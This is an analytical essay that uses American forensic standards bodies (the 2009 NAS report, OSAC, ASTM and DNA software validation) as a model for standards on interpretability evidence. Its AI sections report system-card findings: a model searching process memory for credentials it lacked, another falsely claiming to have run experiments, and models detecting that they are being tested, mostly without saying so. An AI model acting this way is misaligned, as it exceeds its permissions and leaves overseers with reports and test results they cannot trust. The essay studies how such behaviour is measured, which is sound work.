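# Forensic science standards bodies as a model for interpretability protocols

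## Forensic reform after 2009 and the interpretability tools it is compared with

Forensic science is the use of scientific methods to answer questions in criminal investigations and trials, such as whose blood is on a shirt or which pistol fired a bullet. Interpretability is a much younger field whose researchers study an AI model by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. In both fields, specialists produce evidence that other people must act on without being able to check it. A juror cannot redo a fingerprint comparison, and a regulator who reads that a developer found no sign of deception inside a model usually cannot repeat the measurement.

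In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that American courts had for decades accepted several kinds of forensic evidence whose accuracy nobody had properly measured. Since then, agencies, professional bodies and laboratories have built up written standards, error-rate studies, tests of examiners and outside inspections of laboratories, with mixed success. Interpretability has no comparable system, although AI developers already cite evidence from a model's internals when they assess whether it is safe.

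### What the 2009 committee found

Congress ordered the study that became *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a report by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician, chaired the committee that wrote it. The report's central finding was a contrast between DNA analysis and almost every other method examiners used to tie a trace to one person.

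DNA analysis grew out of research biology, and scientists had tested it rigorously before courts came to depend on it. Analysts compare two samples at a fixed set of locations on the genome, and they know from population surveys how common each variant is. They can therefore calculate the probability that two unrelated people match by chance. If one person in ten shared the variant at each of 13 independent locations, the chance that an unrelated person matched at all 13 would be one in ten trillion. Laboratories can still mix up or contaminate samples, and this calculation does not account for those errors.

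Pattern methods have no such mathematical basis. An examiner compares a pattern from the scene with one from a suspect or a suspect's belongings and judges whether they share a source. Fingerprint examiners do this in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The committee thought these steps too loosely specified to be a validated method, since two examiners could follow them and reach different answers. It also rejected the claim that the method had an error rate of zero. Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. The committee accepted that these marks can narrow down the possible guns. But to identify a particular gun, examiners relied on their own judgment of how much agreement was enough, and nobody had done the studies to show how often that judgment was wrong.

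FBI researchers checked microscopic hair comparison directly by testing mitochondrial DNA in 80 comparisons where examiners had found an association. In nine of them, the hairs came from different people. Bite marks had the weakest support. Nobody had established that human teeth are unique or that skin records them accurately, since it stretches, swells and heals, and experts gave widely different answers in controlled comparisons. The committee objected that courts relied on these methods without knowing how often they failed, though it did not call all of them worthless.

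Oversight of the laboratories was also weak. In *Strengthening Oversight of Forensic Science Practice*, the report's seventh chapter, the committee noted that only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required forensic laboratories to meet specific quality standards. Several commentators had told the committee that nearly anyone with a garage and some capital could open a laboratory, a claim it considered only "a bit hyperbolic". It cited the Houston police laboratory, where problems revealed from 2002 onward included misleading statistics and falsified results. About two thirds of fingerprint analyses took place outside crime laboratories, in police identification units that did not participate in accreditation.

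The committee made 13 recommendations. It asked for standard terms and model reports, research on accuracy and examiner bias, and public laboratories that did not answer to police or prosecutors. It wanted accreditation of laboratories and certification of individuals to become compulsory. It proposed a new federal agency, a National Institute of Forensic Science, to run the programme. The agency would be outside the Department of Justice, because a department that prosecutes people has a stake in what the evidence shows. There was also a legal reason to ask for standards. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court had listed the "existence and maintenance of standards controlling the technique's operation" among the factors for judging expert testimony.

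Congress never created the institute. The White House convened a subcommittee of nearly 200 government experts, which worked from July 2009 to the end of 2012. The National Science and Technology Council's *Strengthening the Forensic Sciences* (2014) presented its findings. The subcommittee judged that voluntary policies alone were unlikely to get every laboratory accredited. It also acknowledged that state and local laboratories carry out nearly 95 percent of forensic examinations, which is awkward for any federal plan. In 2013, the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Attorney General until the department let its charter lapse in 2017.

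The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST started in 2014 to draft and endorse standards, is the body that has lasted. It can recommend a standard but cannot make a laboratory adopt one. The country therefore gained much of the capacity to write standards but little of the national authority to impose them that the 2009 committee had asked for. A proposal for an "OSAC for interpretability" adopts only the politically easy half of the 2009 plan.

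### Tools that read a model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token is represented by a long list of numbers called activations. The model computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's using its weights, which are numbers learned in training and then fixed.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs a score for one concept. One of the simplest methods for building a probe appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The researchers wrote one sentence describing the Assistant as an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and another describing it as an AI "having a conversation with a user". They ran the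 model on each sentence, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores any new token by how far its activations point that way.

As an invented example, suppose a model had only three activations per token, with the values (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) on the testing sentence and (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) on the ordinary one. The difference is d = (1.5, 0, −0.5). A new token with activations x = (1.0, 3.0, 0.2) gets a score of d · x = 1.5 × 1.0 + 0 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is high enough for the probe to flag it as test-like. A token with activations (0.1, 3.0, 0.9) scores −0.3 and isn't flagged. Someone still has to choose the threshold for flagging. Real probes use far more activations per token, and many use thousands of examples instead of one pair.

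A probe can find only the concept its maker chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features that are named afterwards. Researchers train the SAE, a second network, to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the original activations from those features. A person or another model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and names it. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong even when the mathematics is sound.

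Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April, describes a large-scale use of an SAE. Researchers sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature of interest reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged episode, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would be used to score its work. The pipeline also had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as when the model was only reading a text about manipulation.

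Probes and SAEs show that a pattern of activity correlates with a concept. To find out whether the pattern affects what the model does, researchers have to interfere with it. One way is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For example, researchers can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" but overwrite the activations at one layer with the stored ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activations at that layer carry the information that determines the answer. If the answer stays the same, they probably don't, or the model has another route to that information.

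Steering is a cruder method. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it writes, or subtract it, and watch how the behaviour changes. The results can show that a feature's label is inadequate. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to push a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials and searched for them in the memory of a running program, while a feature that researchers had named "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic subtracted that feature, the model stopped searching and went about the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic added the feature strongly, the model also stopped searching, but because it refused the task. Anthropic's explanation, which may well be right, is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and a negative connotation. But nobody could have inferred this from the label, and a safety argument based on the label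 alone would have missed it.

Another tool that matters for the 2026 system cards is the activation verbalizer, a language model that researchers have trained to describe activations in ordinary English. Verbalizers are convenient, but Anthropic warns that they may confabulate details. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to trust a concept when the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially across several tokens.

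### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic tests its models largely in staged scenarios, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. If the model under test detects that the scenario is staged, which Anthropic calls evaluation awareness, its good behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Sometimes the model writes that it seems to be in a test. Unverbalized awareness is harder to find, because the model's activations indicate that it represents the scenario as a test but its text gives no hint of this. Only an interpretability tool can find unverbalized awareness, so the evidence for it is entirely internal.

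To measure Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, Anthropic first used a language model judge to remove scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Researchers then applied the verbalizer only at the end of the marker that opens each of the model's turns, and graded its descriptions for signs of a test. They found no awareness of any kind in 83.0 percent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent, and awareness in 7.6 percent, most of it unverbalized.

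How alarming this result is depends partly on the unit counted. Unverbalized awareness appeared in 7.6 percent of turns, 28.7 percent of conversations, and a majority of investigations, though Anthropic suspects that frank "debrief" talk late in some investigations inflated the last count. All three figures come from the same tool and data. A written standard would at least specify which one to report in the summary.

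As a control, Anthropic ran the same search on 465 transcripts of real coding sessions by its own staff. It found signs of test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3 percent. This is good evidence that the verbalizer does not report test awareness indiscriminately, but weaker evidence about the scenarios that matter, because coding sessions have little in common with staged scenarios about shutdown or uranium. Anthropic also noted that false readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

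Two further checks gave uneven support. A probe for evaluation awareness was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so Anthropic used it mainly to pick out individual cases that both methods flagged. In the more informative check, researchers used steering to suppress three directions related to testing and monitoring. For comparison, they also suppressed random directions built from sentences about things like trains arriving and leaving. With the test-related directions suppressed, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved somewhat more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it increased most, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

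Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing had a real but modest effect on the model's behaviour. The steering result is the strongest evidence for this because it involves an intervention and a control. But the researchers ran the experiment on an early version of the model and a slightly different set of scenarios, so readers have to trust that the result carries over to the version that partners received.

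Later system cards took the same approach with new tools. In June, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive", referring to reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal. This is a stronger claim than researchers had made about Mythos Preview in the credential hunt from April, where they found signs that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Getting from "a feature with this label was active" to "the model is aware that it is breaking a rule" takes several inferences, and no agreed document sets out what evidence each of them needs.

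Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, relied on a natural language autoencoder, which likewise turns activations into English. A Claude model used this tool to search transcripts that monitoring had already flagged for places where the internal readout differed from the visible text. In one case, the model under study had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. Any reader of the transcript could establish that this was false, because the model had no means of running code in that session. The readout at those words described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript confirms that the model never ran the experiment, but only the readout indicates that it represented the claim as an invention rather than merely slipping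 into the usual phrasing of test notes.

Anthropic concluded that neither this pattern nor similar ones indicated significant misalignment concerns. The activations all came from an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic's discussion includes no error rate for the readouts and no rule for how much of a pattern would have counted as significant. The conclusion may be sound, but it rests on expert judgement of the kind the 2009 committee found in firearms examination.

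By November, 43 percent of audit transcripts in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a ten-point scale, against 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readouts tie the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The 43 percent is not comparable with April's 7.6 percent, because the unit, the pipeline and the threshold had all changed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) drew attention to the card and objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The steering experiment had supplied such an estimate for Mythos Preview.

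These measurements inform larger decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes. An instrument that undercounts awareness would therefore weaken that claim, and with it the argument that the models are safe to use. Internal evidence is only one of several supports for that argument, though. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" that summer, it cited a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason.

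### Reliability and validity

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer each time on the same material, and valid if that answer is right. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Probes are prone to this fault. With fixed weights and a fixed text, the Sonnet 5 probe will return practically the same score every time it runs. But the two sentences used to build it differ in more than the idea of testing. One is longer and contains the word "simulated". The resulting direction might respond to talk of simulations, or to something stranger, with complete consistency. Anthropic conceded that probes "may encode spurious concepts".

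Its own data give some support to this worry. Besides using probes, the researchers asked Sonnet 5 after each transcript how likely it was that the session had been a synthetic evaluation. They then compared real working sessions that Sonnet 5 had produced with real sessions that it had not. The probes gave higher awareness scores to the sessions Sonnet 5 had not produced, but Sonnet 5 rated its own sessions as more likely to be synthetic. Both measures can be right only if the model's state changed between the session and the question, which is possible because the question can prompt new reasoning. Otherwise, at least one of them is measuring something other than awareness during the session.

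Reliability is harder to achieve in forensic science than in interpretability, because human examiners do not repeat their judgments exactly. Bite-mark experts disagreed with one another, so their method failed on reliability before the question of validity came up. In interpretability, repeating a run is easy and proves little. Agreement between teams is harder to get, because a second team that writes its own contrasting sentences will get a different probe. In a 2016 report on forensic methods, President Obama's science advisers grouped repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy under the term "foundational validity" and asked for evidence of all three before a method was used in court.

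### The parts of the forensic system

The American system starts from a written standard. OSAC's committees draft many of these, and standards developing organizations such as ASTM and the Academy Standards Board publish them after a formal consensus process. A laboratory can follow a standard exactly and still use a method that does not work, so the method also has to be validated through experiments on samples whose true source the researchers know. These experiments include black-box studies, which count examiners' errors. Validation studies measure how well a method works in general, while proficiency tests show whether a particular laboratory or examiner gets the right answer with it. Proficiency tests are most informative when the people taking them do not know that the sample is a test. In accreditation, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an outside body judges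 whether a laboratory is competent to perform a listed set of tests. If the method is a computer program, as it always is in interpretability, somebody also has to test it again whenever the version changes.

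## How forensic standards are written, approved and adopted

Fiber examiners compare threads, fabric and rope to judge, for example, whether fibers on a victim's coat could have come from a suspect's car seat. In September 2026, OSAC replaced its draft standard for training these examiners with a published one, ASTM E3405-26. The training syllabus took nearly five years to agree on.

### One standard from draft to publication

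The first record of the standard is ASTM's *New Practice for a Forensic Fiber Training Program* (2021), a project-list entry dated 28 October 2021. OSAC's Trace Materials Subcommittee wrote the text and released a first version for public comment in March 2022, OSAC's *Standard Practice for a Forensic Fiber Training Program* (2022), numbered OSAC 2022-N-0018. It had a revised version ready by December. The draft joined the OSAC Registry, a public list of standards that OSAC endorses, on 5 January 2023, as OSAC (2023) announced in its monthly bulletin. It was listed as an "OSAC Proposed Standard", which meant that laboratories could start using it while ASTM worked on a final text.

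The syllabus in the December 2022 OSAC version covers topics from how fibers move between surfaces to cognitive bias and courtroom testimony. A trainee works under a qualified examiner, takes part in a mock trial, and must pass a test that imitates real casework before handling evidence under supervision. Each laboratory sets its own pass criteria for that test.

Some drafts also went to a panel of outside reviewers. According to OSAC's *Scientific & Technical Review (STR) Process* (2023), this step was compulsory for drafts about methods, validation, quality assurance, and reporting or testimony. Training is not on that list, and the fiber-training draft appears to have gone forward without a panel, although its companion, a guide to the examination of fibers, had one. Under OSAC's *Terms of Reference for Scientific and Technical Review Panels* (2020), a panel had at least five members,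 none of whom had helped write the draft. Two thirds of them had to approve the final report, which was supposed to acknowledge any disagreement on major issues.

The panel that reviewed the fiber guide first met on 12 April 2022 and reported on 19 October. *STRP Final Report OSAC 2022-S-0019 Standard Guide for Forensic Examination of Fibers* (Green, Ausdemore and colleagues, 2022) is the work of eight reviewers, five of them from police or other crime laboratories. They suggested, though not unanimously, that laboratories might withhold certain information from examiners running instrumental tests, so that it could not bias them. The subcommittee replied that some laboratories lacked the resources. The panel accepted this but recorded that such limits had ruled out a procedure that might have been useful. It also withdrew its own suggestion that the drafters list colorless round polyester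 among the fibers too common to mean much, because it decided that this overstated how common those fibers are. The report gives no minority view on any of its seven criteria. Outside review evidently caught errors, including the reviewers' own, but it did not push laboratories to adopt a safeguard for which some reportedly lacked the resources.

The next stage, balloting at ASTM, was the slow one. ASTM's members vote on a text by ballot, and negative votes must be resolved before publication. ASTM lists five ballots on the fiber-training text in 2023 and 2024, one in a subcommittee and four in the full forensic committee. Four of the five ended in a decision to ballot again, and the fifth left negative votes to resolve. In its July bulletin, OSAC (2026) reported that the standard had been published. The draft moved to the Registry's archive on 1 September, when the published version replaced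 it, according to OSAC (2026).

| Date | Step | Months since ASTM opened the project |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2021 | ASTM opens the project | 0 |
| March 2022 | OSAC releases the draft for comment | about 5 |
| 5 January 2023 | OSAC lists the draft on the Registry | 14 |
| By July 2026 | ASTM publishes E3405-26 | about 56 |
| 1 September 2026 | E3405-26 replaces the draft | 58 |

About three quarters of the time therefore passed after OSAC had approved the draft. This is not unusual, as OSAC's *Registry Approval Process* says the stage at a standards developing organization (SDO) "may take several years". OSAC's *Standard Practice for a Physical Fit Analysis Training Program* (2023), which concerns matching the edges of torn or broken objects, was quicker. ASTM's version replaced the November 2023 Registry draft just under three years later, on the same day as the fiber standard. OSAC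 can also be slow. ASTM had published the companion fiber guide by the December 2025 bulletin from OSAC (2025), but the guide did not replace its draft on the Registry until July 2026.

### Who sits on the committees and how they vote

OSAC has 19 subcommittees, each covering one discipline or a few related ones. They answer to eight Scientific Area Committees, which answer to a governing board, the Forensic Science Standards Board. Under the charter that OSAC (2025) issued that December, practitioners may make up at most 70 percent of a subcommittee, with targets of 20 percent from federal bodies, 30 percent from state and local ones, and 20 percent from elsewhere. The remaining 30 percent or more include researchers, statisticians, lawyers, quality specialists and experts on human error. Members serve three-year terms, at most two in a row, and sit as individuals rather than as delegates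 of their employers. The board's seven seats for professional associations are an exception, and one of those goes to the association of firearm examiners.

A standard moves forward only if two thirds of a unit's whole membership vote for it. A subcommittee of 20 therefore needs 14 votes, and it can have up to 14 practitioners. If they all agree, they can pass a standard without a vote from any scientist or lawyer outside their trade. The charter sets the membership shares as a general target, and practitioners do not vote as a bloc, but the rules still favour the people who will have to follow the standard.

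At the next level up, a nine-member Standards Review Panel has made the final decision on drafts since October 2025. OSAC's *Standards Review Panel* (2026) lists a chair, two researchers, two practitioners, and one expert each in law, statistics, quality assurance and human factors. A draft needs six votes, so the four experts from law, statistics, quality assurance and human factors could block it together. The area committees now have up to four voting positions for the same specialisms, which may be half the votes on a small committee.

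OSAC members are supposed to discuss dissenting opinions and try to resolve them, but under the OSAC charter "the process moves forward after the required level of support is achieved." Meetings are closed to the public unless NIST's programme office agrees otherwise. Outsiders can comment on a draft for 30 days, and the subcommittee that wrote it decides what to do with their comments.

The SDOs have their own rules for balance. The Academy Standards Board (ASB), part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, assigns its work to consensus bodies of 7 to 25 people. A notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) lists the interest categories for one forensic standard: academics and researchers, general interest, jurisprudence and criminal justice, producers, and government and non-government users. Filling such categories takes effort. In September 2026, ASTM's forensic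 committee was still appealing for more "consumers", such as regulators and courts, and more producers of equipment and services.

### The reorganizations of October 2020 and October 2025

OSAC originally listed only published standards on its Registry, and its final technical review came after publication. If reviewers found a fault then, the document might have to go through the SDO again. According to OSAC, the 2020 reorganization moved review and public comment earlier and opened the Registry to drafts. It also dissolved the separate committees of legal, statistical, quality and human-factors experts and gave their members votes on the subcommittees. The number of area committees rose from five to seven, and the number of subcommittees fell from 25 to 22.

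The 2025 change mainly affected who approves standards. Previously, the governing board voted on every standard before it was listed. OSAC transferred that power to the new review panel for drafts and to the area committees for published standards, and it announced a common scoring rubric. The review panel is a standing body that replaces the separate panels formed for each draft. This should make decisions more consistent, though its nine members cannot know every discipline as well as a panel chosen for a particular draft.

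OSAC also closed three subcommittees, which covered fire and explosion investigation, speaker recognition, and forensic odontology (dental evidence, including bite marks). SDOs can still publish standards in these fields and have them considered for the Registry. A new area committee for emerging technologies assigns new topics to small task groups, then decides whether to give each topic a permanent place or drop it.

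Under the current procedure, a subcommittee needs the board's approval for the idea before it starts writing. Reviewers comment on the draft at the same time as the public, the subcommittee revises it, and the area committee and the review panel score the result. After an SDO publishes its version, the subcommittee and area committee examine that text as well, because it may have changed. OSAC's August meeting agenda, *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026), lists five published standards that did not pass at this stage. One was the 2025 edition of a guide to sampling seized drugs. The guide's 2016 edition had been among the most widely used standards on the Registry.

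### How many laboratories use the standards

The Registry has grown quickly. Jones's *Tracking Implementation of Standards on the OSAC Registry* counted 46 standards in summer 2021 and 95 a year later. There were 178 in January 2024. OSAC (2024) counted 211 that November, 64 of them still drafts. The total reached 262 in September 2026. By late November, OSAC's online list had several newer entries, three of them for firearm and toolmark examiners, but no new total.

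Use of the standards is harder to measure because no one is required to adopt them or to tell OSAC if they do. OSAC began accepting voluntary declarations of adoption in October 2019 and reported that 150 forensic service providers from 31 states and four foreign countries had submitted one by January 2024. The number passed 245 in 2025 and 290 in September 2026.

These providers are a minority of those who could take part. The survey instructions from OSAC (2026) refer to 423 traditional crime laboratories in a 2020 federal census, and to thousands of other providers, such as police identification units and crime scene teams. Dividing 290 by 423 would overstate the share taking part, since those other providers can report too. OSAC called the 245 "only a small fraction" of the providers to whom the standards apply.

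A declaration can also mean very little. Providers choose one of five answers for each standard: full implementation, partial implementation, not yet or undecided, will not implement, and not applicable. Full implementation means the organization follows every requirement. Partial implementation covers anything less, whether the laboratory is waiting for equipment or has decided to ignore a section. The survey procedure includes no outside check of the answers. A provider can get a certificate for adopting part of one standard, according to a factsheet from OSAC (2023).

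In January 2024 the 150 providers reported 2,259 full or partial implementations, or about 15 each. That may be a respectable number, since many of the 178 standards would not apply to a given laboratory. But the total combines full and partial implementations, so it does not show how many requirements laboratories follow. In earlier surveys, according to Jones, 138 providers had adopted at least part of one standard in 2021 and 128 in 2022, although the Registry had doubled in the meantime. Different providers may have answered each survey, but adding standards to the Registry did not by itself increase the number of users.

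ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation standard, was the second most widely adopted entry in January 2024, with 93 providers. This suggests that laboratories respond more to outside inspection than to encouragement.

### An international standard for the whole process

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories of any kind. ISO 21043, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the first international standard to cover the forensic process from the scene to the courtroom. Part 1 sets the vocabulary, and Part 2 covers recognizing, recording, collecting, transporting and storing items. Parts 3, 4 and 5, published in 2025, cover analysis, interpretation and reporting. OSAC (2026) announced in February that NIST had obtained a limited number of copies for state and local providers to download for free. OSAC's board planned to review the series at its September meeting, and American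 laboratories are still working out how it fits with their own standards.

Dividing standards into separate parts for analysis and interpretation would be useful for interpretability. Analysis produces a result, such as the dyes in two fibers or the score of a probe, and interpretation uses that result to support a claim about what happened. When Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that its actions were transgressive, it combined the two in one sentence. If each had its own requirements, a developer would have to state the measurement first and then defend the inference.

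### What the same procedure would require of interpretability

A standards body needs a convenor, and OSAC's is NIST, which supplies the staff and money, has a vote on the governing board, and reserves the right to dissolve the organization. This leaves OSAC exposed to changes in government priorities, as the lapse of the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2017 shows. But a public measurement agency has an advantage over an industry association, because it does not sell the systems being assessed. OSAC's existing work would not meet the need for interpretability standards. According to OSAC, ASTM has begun a standard on governing the use of AI in forensic laboratories, but it covers the use of AI to examine evidence rather than how to examine the AI itself.

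Membership would be the hardest thing to copy. Forensic practitioners work for many laboratories, while the people who run interpretability tools on the most capable models mostly work for the few companies that build those models. With a 70 percent practitioner share, staff of those companies could outvote everyone else and write the rules for evidence about their own products. A limit per employer would help, and so would a blocking vote for outside statisticians, academic researchers and the regulators who have to rely on the results. OSAC's rule that voting members be American citizens or permanent residents would also exclude much of the expertise, because interpretability researchers work in several countries.

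A public registry would be easier for interpretability than for forensic science. OSAC has to persuade thousands of providers to respond to its survey, and it publishes the results without identifying them. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a registry could list each by name and show whether it follows each standard fully, partly or not at all. Each developer could repeat its declaration in the system card for each model, where readers could compare it with the evidence. A developer could answer "Will not implement" if it gave a reason, and one that answered "Partial" would have to list what it left out.

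The timetable is the part of the forensic model that fits interpretability worst. Anthropic published system cards for successive models in April, June, September and November 2026, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, about 25 models would have come out in the 58 months the fiber-training standard took, and about four in the ten months between its first public draft and its listing on the Registry.

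A standard need not change with every new model, just as a fiber standard does not change with every new shirt. Changes in the tools are a more serious problem. Anthropic searched for hidden awareness of testing with one kind of tool in April and had moved to another by September. The outside panel on the fiber guide took longer than that to finish its report, so if it had been reviewing a standard for the April tool, its report would have come out after Anthropic had switched.

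One way around this is to set requirements for performance instead of equipment. The guidance that Green and colleagues worked from allows a standard to set the smallest amount of a substance that a method must detect, without naming the instrument. An interpretability standard could likewise require developers to report how often their tool flags ordinary conversations as tests, whatever the tool is. Such a requirement would still apply after several generations of probes.

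The other is to rely on listed drafts. Laboratories could use the fiber-training draft from January 2023, more than three years before ASTM published the final text, and most of the practical benefit probably came from that step. Interpretability researchers could stop at listed drafts for their first few documents, provided that each draft had an expiry date. OSAC's board reviews Registry entries after five years and decides whether to extend, withdraw or replace them. In January 2026, it extended two training standards from 2020 by three years (OSAC, 2026). A review every year, or whenever the method changes, would suit a probe or an autoencoder better. That would be a lot of work for a small field. Forensic standards have over 1,000 contributors, by OSAC's count, so interpretability would do better to maintain five documents properly than to aim for 262.

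## Standards a laboratory can meet without showing that its method works

A laboratory's declaration that it follows a standard is only as informative as the standard's requirements. In *Vacuous standards*, Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan (2020) argued that some forensic standards require so little that following them is no evidence of a valid method. The requirements of these "vacuous" standards are usually few and often vague, and a laboratory can easily meet them all without getting scientifically valid results.

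Both of their examples were standards for bloodstain pattern analysis, in which examiners use stains to infer where blood came from and how it got there. ASB had published both from OSAC drafts. The first, on quality assurance, required laboratories to have written procedures but let them decide almost all of the content. The second, on validation, did not explain how to validate any particular method, even though examiners do tasks as different as estimating the angle at which a drop landed and distinguishing blood cast off a knife from blood that dripped from a wound. It required laboratories to validate a procedure before using it, but immediately listed exceptions.

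The three authors proposed eight requirements for any validation standard and found none of them in the bloodstain standard. Laboratories should test the whole method, on material like their casework, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Examiners should not be able to know or work out the answers. Laboratories should run enough trials to support the error rate they claim. A hundred false positives in 1,000 trials support a rate of about 10 percent, but one false positive in 10 trials does not, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent.

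The authors thought it "better to have no standard than to have a vacuous standard", because a judge who learns that a standard exists may not inquire further. They are right where courts rely on compliance. Elsewhere, a weak standard does little harm, and its publisher can improve it. For example, ASB (2026) was taking comments until July on a second edition of the quality-assurance standard. The authors chose their two examples because OSAC was then considering both for its Registry, so the paper doesn't show how common vacuous standards are.

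Five people responded to *Vacuous standards* in 2021. One of them, Mary McKiel, was at ASB, according to the conference listing for *What They Don't Know Can Kill You* (Forry, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021). The five described how ASB turns an OSAC draft into a published standard and argued, as quoted by their critics, that the consensus process yields "more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards". *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) objected that none of this addressed what the two standards contained. The critics have the better argument, because agreement among experts cannot make a method sound. ASB gives a stronger defence of loose wording in its answers to comments on another standard, ASB 018.

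### What DNA mixture software calculates

ASB's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, covers software that interprets DNA from several people at once, such as a swab from a door handle. The software's output is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

E is the DNA data from the sample. H1 is usually the proposition that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H2 that an unknown, unrelated person did instead. Suppose only one person left the DNA, and the suspect has the same profile, which one person in 100 shares. The data are certain under H1 and have a probability of 0.01 under H2, so the ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100. In a town where 10,000 other people could have left the DNA, about 100 of them would also match, so a ratio of 100 does not mean the odds are 100 to 1 that the suspect left it.

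With mixtures, the answer also depends on how many people contributed, which the analyst has to estimate. In an invented case, the analyst tests a single location on the genome, where everyone carries two variants. The sample shows four variants, A, B, C and D, each making up 10 percent of the variants in the population. The suspect has two copies of A.

If the analyst assumes two contributors, the suspect and one other person can supply at most three different variants, so the data are impossible under H1 and the ratio is 0. If the analyst assumes three, the two unknown people must supply B, C and D, and no variant outside the four. The probability of that is 60 × 0.1⁴ = 0.006, where 60 is the number of ways to arrange the variants. Three unknown people would produce the same data with a probability of 1,560 × 0.1⁶ = 0.00156. The ratio is then 0.006 / 0.00156, or about 3.8. The assumed number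 of contributors therefore determines whether the data exclude the suspect or weakly favour the suspect's presence.

Real programs combine many locations and allow for missing or spurious variants, but they are still sensitive to this input and others. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that lists more than 20 factors affecting performance, and mentions a 2016 case in which two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

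### Five validation reports compared with ASB 018

ASB 018 requires two kinds of validation. The developer or another laboratory tests the software in general, and then each laboratory that wants to use it carries out its own "internal" validation. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined the internal kind in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treating it as a form of audit. They found five reports on a program called STRmix in a voluntary public repository, which ran to over 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police.

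The team extracted every instruction in ASB 018 that used the word "shall" and applied to internal validation. They turned each into a question to ask of a report and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. For example, laboratories must perform "sufficient studies" to address variability in testing and interpretation, and the team accepted any report in which the laboratory tested at least two samples capturing at least one source of variability. One requirement, that internal validation stay within the conditions covered by developmental validation, was impossible to fail because ASB 018 defines developmental validation so broadly that the internal study itself could count as part of it.

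All five reports could pass as compliant. The team then compared them with the apparent purpose of the standard, which defines internal validation partly as a way to determine the system's limitations. None of the reports used an observed failure to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse. After several false negatives, in which the software's ratio wrongly counted against a true contributor, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution". New York wrote that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated what rates would be acceptable.

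Some laboratories decided to report likelihood ratios within a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This guards against overstating weak results, but it doesn't prevent a very high ratio for the wrong person.

The most serious fault concerns the number of contributors. When Palm Beach and Maryland measured how often the software was wrong, they gave it the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in such samples. The Palm Beach and Maryland figures therefore show how often the software is wrong only when the analyst counts the contributors correctly.

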